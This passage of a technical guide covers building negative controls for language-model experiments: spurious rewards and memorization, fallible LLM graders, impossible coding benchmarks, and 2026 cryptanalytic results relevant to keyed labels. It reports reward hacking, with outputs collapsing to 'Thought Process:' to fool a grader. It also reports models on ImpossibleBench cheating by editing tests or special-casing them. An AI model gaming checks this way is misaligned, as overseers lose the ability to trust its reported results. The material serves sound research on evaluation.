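In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became more confident about the answers to MATH-500 problems while its predictions of the full text, including the questions, got worse. Llama did not show this divergence. They traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers by copying internal activations from the trained model into the original one, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting certain neurons in those layers. But their evidence is partly circular because they treated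 a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which could also happen for other reasons.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm favors what a model already tends to do. The algorithm limits how much an update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, the upper limit for a word at 85% is 102%, which it can never reach, so random updates tend to reinforce words that were already likely. Qwen usually reasons well when it writes its solutions as code, so this bias could improve its answers without any memorization.

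Peter Chen and colleagues calculated that the bias is too small to explain the gains. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. They argued that random rewards harm accurate models less because these models produce fewer wrong answers to reward by accident.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to test versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. At the end of the main training stage, random rewards raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. Early in the second stage, which used more task-focused data, they raised it by an average of 26.8 points from a starting level of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the second stage, the average change varied erratically, from a loss of 11.8 points to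 the gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The version from the second stage gained more. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both versions received the same accidental rewards. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The prompts contained no math problems, so the training can't have taught the model how to solve particular ones. It more likely led the model to use skills it already had.

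The 68.5% figure is the best of many runs, and picking that run requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but their proof covers only procedures that make every decision without checking the answers, so it doesn't cover this figure. The averages avoid this problem because they don't involve picking a run.

As of late 2026, Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question. The evidence that Qwen memorized much of MATH-500 is strong, but the OLMo-2 results suggest that memorized test answers do not fully explain the gains.

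An experimenter who wants a negative control should therefore randomize the hard test labels as well as the training labels or rewards. If Shao and colleagues had graded their model against random answers, it would have scored at chance no matter how much of MATH-500 it remembered.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

Language models that grade other models' answers can be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which graders received only a single symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:" instead of a real answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When researchers used a vulnerable grader to reward a model during reinforcement learning, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

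A control with random labels would expose this fault. The score would stay high with true-random labels, and it would still be high after the experimenter redrew the labels for the saved answers. By the third step of the sequence, this result indicates a grading fault.

The control is much less sensitive to graders that accept near misses. One mathematics grader in the survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. This helps a model that makes small slips on real problems, but if the control's correct answers are random five-digit numbers, it raises a guesser's chance of success only from 1 in 90,000 to 3 in 90,000. The experimenter can find such faults by giving the grader answers that are slightly wrong.

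Graders can also reject correct answers. Rule-based mathematics graders reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected format. A control with random labels can't detect this error, because it contains few correct answers beyond lucky guesses. The planted-leak arm is more informative because if the model has memorized 150 leaked answers out of 1,500 and the grader rejects a tenth of all correct answers, the expected score falls from 32.5% to about 29%.

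Programming tasks allow a control on which an honest model should almost never succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, October 2025) adapts tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench by changing the automatic tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In one version, a test requires a slightly wrong result. In another, two tests require different results for the same input. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so a pass means that the model cheated, for example by editing the tests or adding a special case for the altered test. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first version.

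The pass rate measures cheating only if the altered tests contradict the instructions. An honest program may pass if the instructions leave the disputed detail open or if an altered test is too weak to detect the difference. SWE-bench's original tests already have gaps. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a known-incorrect solution that passed. Repairing the tests can introduce new errors. In the same study, 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote rejected the benchmark's own correct solution.

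Before using an impossible programming task as a control, the experimenter should run the original benchmark's correct solution against the altered tests. If that solution passes, the task is not impossible, and a model that passes the tests may not have cheated.

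## When the hardness assumption may be false

If a model still predicts keyed labels after the experimenter has isolated the key, but scores at chance on true-random labels handled identically, the hardness assumption may be false. Experimenters should be slow to accept that explanation, although results from 2026 have made it more plausible for some assumptions than for others.

### How far an alarm should move belief

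A model can succeed on a control through a real break only if all of the following hold:

- Some method predicts the labels with much less work than the assumption allows.
- The method is cheap enough for the experiment's computation and labeled examples.
- The model finds the method and carries it out on the test questions.

All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. For a standard cipher such as AES, suppose each condition has a 1% chance of holding if the ones above it hold. The probability of a break is then 0.01³, or one in a million. For a newer structured scheme, whose security depends on an algebraic problem with extra symmetries, suppose each chance is 10%, which gives one in a thousand. Suppose also that 10% of experimental pipelines have a fault, that the control detects 80% of faults, and that luck alone triggers the alarm one time in 1,000. A real break always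 triggers it, so Bayes' rule gives

P(break | alarm) = P(break) ÷ P(alarm)

where P(alarm) is roughly 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.001, or 0.081.

| Explanation | AES, before the alarm | AES, after | Structured scheme, before | Structured scheme, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | 10% | 98.9% | 10% | 97.7% |
| Luck | – | 1.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Real break | 0.0001% | 0.0012% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The alarm makes a break about 12 times more probable in both cases, but a fault is still by far the most likely explanation. The alarm would be more informative if pipelines were more reliable. If only 1% had a fault, the same alarm would make a break at least 100 times more probable.

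Follow-up runs can shift the odds much further, because they rule out faults but not real breaks. The next table assumes that a real break survives every check. The share of remaining faults that would survive is again an illustrative number.

| Evidence | Remaining faults that would survive | Odds of fault to break, AES | Odds of fault to break, structured scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | – | 80,000 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
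| Keyed labels still give a high score with fresh keys, but true-random labels give chance | 1 in 20 | 4,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| The high score continues with a key from an isolated machine | 1 in 10 | 400 to 1 | 2 to 5 |
| The model also succeeds on an outsider's challenge | 1 in 1,000 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2,500 |

Once the key is isolated, a break becomes more likely than a fault for the structured scheme. For AES, a fault is still 400 times as likely as a break given the same evidence, and even success on an outsider's challenge raises the probability of a break only to 71%.

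### Which assumptions weakened in 2026

The clearest case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem and is a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if someone could find one efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, and with it a better attack, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to restore the original security.

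HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, although Anthropic had sent them the details the month before. Researchers broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, more completely, in an hour on a laptop. Surviving a few years of review is therefore weak evidence that a new structured scheme is secure.

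In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind the new encryption standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The new algorithm exploits these properties, while the most practical earlier attacks made essentially no use of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, expects the attack to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. An experimenter who builds a control on learning with errors should therefore use the unstructured version.

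*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two older assumptions from complexity theory. The textbook method for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent. A similar hypothesis put the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The paper reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

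The same algorithm refuted several related hypotheses. For years, researchers had shown that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another, and they took these reductions as evidence that all the problems were hard. But the reductions also meant that once someone found a faster algorithm for one problem, many of the others had one too. Hardness assumptions linked in this way are therefore much less reassuring than the same number of independent ones.

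The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. It states that the time required grows exponentially in *n*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26, 2026 that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic also found an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

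2<sup>O(n log log n ÷ √log n)</sup>

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Brunner and colleagues show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990, is still plausible and can replace ETH in many proofs with only a small loss in the exponent.

PRFs may still exist, because the new 3SAT algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. But the refutation of ETH did have some consequences for cryptography. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result and need no quantum computer.

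On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online. The flaws are mathematical and do not come from software bugs. They do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

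The companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces public-key methods such as RSA. The weaknesses are therefore more likely to be in public-key methods, but the announcement leaves open whether they also affect symmetric functions such as AES, which use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Using factoring or RSA as a control is now risky, and outsiders cannot estimate how risky, particularly if the experimenter is testing an unreleased model.

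### Why most breaks would not help a model

Cryptographers call an attack a break if it takes less work than the designers promised. An attack that found an AES-256 key in 2<sup>200</sup> operations instead of 2<sup>256</sup> would be a historic result, but the labels in a control would remain unpredictable. The control needs concrete security only against a budget of about 10<sup>27</sup> (2<sup>90</sup>) operations, the size of the largest training runs.

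| Target | What the 2026 result achieves | Cost or gain at a particular size |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version | Faster recovery of the key | About 2<sup>38</sup>, down from 2<sup>64</sup> |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones | Still needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | Recovery of the key | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
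| ML-KEM-512, a structured-lattice standard | A quantum algorithm that scales much better with the size of the lattice's structured parts | Far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations |
| 3SUM | n<sup>1.9992</sup> steps instead of n² | About 2% fewer steps for a trillion numbers, ignoring constant factors |
| 3SAT | Slightly less than exponential time | No gain below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables |

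The figure for 3SAT comes from *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), which calculates the input size at which algorithms of this type begin to beat older ones. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Although the hypothesis is false, neither algorithm would have invalidated an experiment that relied on it for a 3SAT task of any practical size.

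Only the attacks on HAWK-256 and LEA take little enough compute to run in an experiment, and neither target was a sensible basis for a control. Breaking HAWK-256 already took only about 2<sup>64</sup> work, which is within reach of a large training run. The LEA attack does not work on the full cipher, but it is a warning for experimenters who vary the number of rounds in a cipher to set a task's difficulty. The best published attack on 13 rounds had needed 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages and 2<sup>86</sup> units of work, so 13 rounds would have looked safe for a hard class. The new attack needs fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> messages.

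An attack also needs enough labels. The attack on seven-round AES requires about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, but a typical easy set has only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and the experimenter chooses them.

Even an attack that needs little computation would affect the control only if the model could carry it out. Claude found its attacks through research, not by training on labeled examples. For HAWK, a team of Claude agents had access to published research, Python, the mathematics program Sage and occasional human guidance. For AES, the model initially responded that improvement was impossible. It then wrote about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) over roughly a week, while a researcher urged it to look for original ideas.

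A model fine-tuned to answer science questions with a single letter has no comparable opportunity. It would have to learn the attack gradually during training, and, as with parities, partial progress would not raise its score. For example, with AES or HMAC, a key with one wrong bit produces labels that match the correct ones only about half the time.

The experimenter should assign a higher probability to a break when testing an agent that can run code and work for days. The Hacker News (2026) reports on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks from universities and Anthropic. The five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the easier tier, and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. Few people may ever have seriously tried to break an obscure cipher, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it would withstand such an agent.

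Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the test questions look like code-breaking exercises, a model may refuse to try, and generalization will appear to fail because of the refusal rather than the task's hardness. Science questions with keyed labels avoid this problem because their text doesn't mention cryptography.

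### Choosing a safer assumption

Standard symmetric functions such as HMAC-SHA-256 and AES-256 are the best default. They do not depend on the kind of algebraic problem that made HAWK and structured lattices vulnerable, and AES has received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm since its adoption in 2001. They are also fast, so the extra security adds no noticeable computing time.

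Experimenters should avoid assumptions that only separate one polynomial running time from another. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) studies cryptographic systems based on such assumptions, which have to resist only attackers with moderately more computing time than the honest users. The classic example is Ralph Merkle's 1978 method for agreeing on a secret key, in which the users take N steps and an attacker needs about N².

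That gap is too small for a control. If the experimenter uses a million steps to make each label, an attacker needs a trillion, which a modern graphics processor can perform in less than a second. For the attack to take 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the experimenter would need more than 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> for every label. Finding a hidden 3SUM solution among 10,000 numbers was also an unsuitable task, even while the 3SUM hypothesis stood, because the textbook method takes only around 100 million steps.

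An unconditional proof of hardness would remove the problem, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the 2026 refutations show why such proofs are valuable. But researchers cannot yet prove even that some function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with input length.

The labeling script should also let an experimenter replace the function by changing a single setting, so that a suspicious control can be rerun the same day. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), a news report on official advice to government networks, treats the ability to switch algorithms as the measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one of them.

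### Combining two functions

An experimenter who does not want to rely on a single function can combine two. Let F and G be functions with independent random keys *k* and *j*, and define the label as

H(x) = F<sub>k</sub>(x) ⊕ G<sub>j</sub>(x)

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. H is a PRF if either F or G is one. The proof turns any attack on H into an attack on F.

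1. Suppose a distinguisher D can tell H from a random function with advantage ε. Build a new distinguisher, D′, for the game against F.
2. D′ draws its own random key *j* for G and starts D.
3. Whenever D asks for the label of an input *x*, D′ sends *x* to the challenger, receives a bit *y*, and gives D the bit y ⊕ G<sub>j</sub>(x).
4. If the challenger is using F<sub>k</sub>, D receives exactly the labels of H.
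5. If the challenger is using a random function, *y* is a fair coin toss for each new input and is independent of G<sub>j</sub>(x). Combining a fair coin toss with an independent bit gives another fair coin toss, so D receives the labels of a random function.
6. D′ gives the same verdict as D, so its advantage against F is also ε.

D′ does the same computation as D, plus one evaluation of G per label. Therefore, if F is a PRF, ε must be negligible, however weak G is. The same argument with F and G exchanged proves the case where G is a PRF.

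For example, suppose G is flawed and returns 1 for 90% of inputs. If F returns 1 half the time and independently of G, the combined label is still 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

The keys must be independent. If the experimenter used the same function and key twice, every label would be 0. If two different functions shared a key, a flaw in one could reveal the key for both.

The two functions should also have as little in common as possible. HMAC-SHA-256 and AES-CMAC, a standard way of applying AES to text of any length, make a good pair. Hashing each question with SHA-256 and then encrypting it with AES, instead of using AES-CMAC, would make both halves of the label depend on SHA-256. CIRG similarly encourages combining public-key schemes with different mathematical foundations.

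A model that can break one function is more likely to be able to break another, so the chance that both fail is higher than it would be if the failures were independent. If HMAC and AES each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be one in a trillion. If 1% of the models that broke HMAC could also break AES, it would be one in 100 million.

Combining the functions also protects against the exposure of one key. A model that finds *j* can compute G<sub>j</sub>(x) for every question but still cannot predict F<sub>k</sub>(x). The experimenter should therefore keep the keys on separate machines. But combining the functions does not help if the final labels leak, because the model can then give the correct answers without computing either function.

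The experiment still needs the true-random arm, both as a backup in case the two functions fail and as a comparison to distinguish a broken function from a leak.

### What would establish a real break

The strongest evidence against the hardness assumption would be a recovered key. If a model, or a program derived from it, outputs a 256-bit key, anyone can check the key within seconds by recomputing the labels. The chance that an unrelated key would match 1,000 yes/no labels is one in 2<sup>1000</sup>. But the model could have read the key in a file, so the recovery has to work on keys that the original experimenters never possessed.

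Anthropic tested its LEA attack by choosing random keys and checking that the attack recovered them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a full attack like the one on the small version of HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because its discoverers can share the code for others to run. Theoretical speedups are much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the one intended.

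A model might predict labels without revealing a key or an explanation. An independent cryptographer could then test it with a challenge.

1. The experimenter freezes the model's starting weights and the training code and gives the cryptographer copies.
2. The cryptographer draws fresh keys for several batches of new questions. For some batches, chosen secretly, they use coin tosses instead.
3. They publish a cryptographic commitment to all the labels, such as a hash of the labels and a long random string, so that they cannot change the labels later.
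4. They release the questions with labels for the easy ones only. The experimenter trains a fresh copy of the model on each batch and returns predictions for the hard ones.
5. The cryptographer reveals the labels, the random string and the keys, and anyone can grade the predictions.

If the model has broken the function, it should beat chance on the keyed batches and score at chance on the coin-toss batches. If it beats chance on both, the challenge leaks the answers. Someone guessing on 1,000 yes/no questions would get 600 or more right less than once in a billion attempts, so even 60% accuracy would be convincing evidence that the model isn't guessing.

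Which tasks the model succeeds on is further evidence of whether it has found a real attack. A real attack should normally stop working when the experimenter switches to an unrelated function, and it should usually get harder with more rounds of encryption, unlike Dani and colleagues' apparent success with SPECK.

If the evidence against a widely used function holds up, the experimenter should tell the people responsible for it before publishing. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers advance notice even though nobody had deployed the scheme. A working attack on HMAC or AES would put many existing systems at risk.
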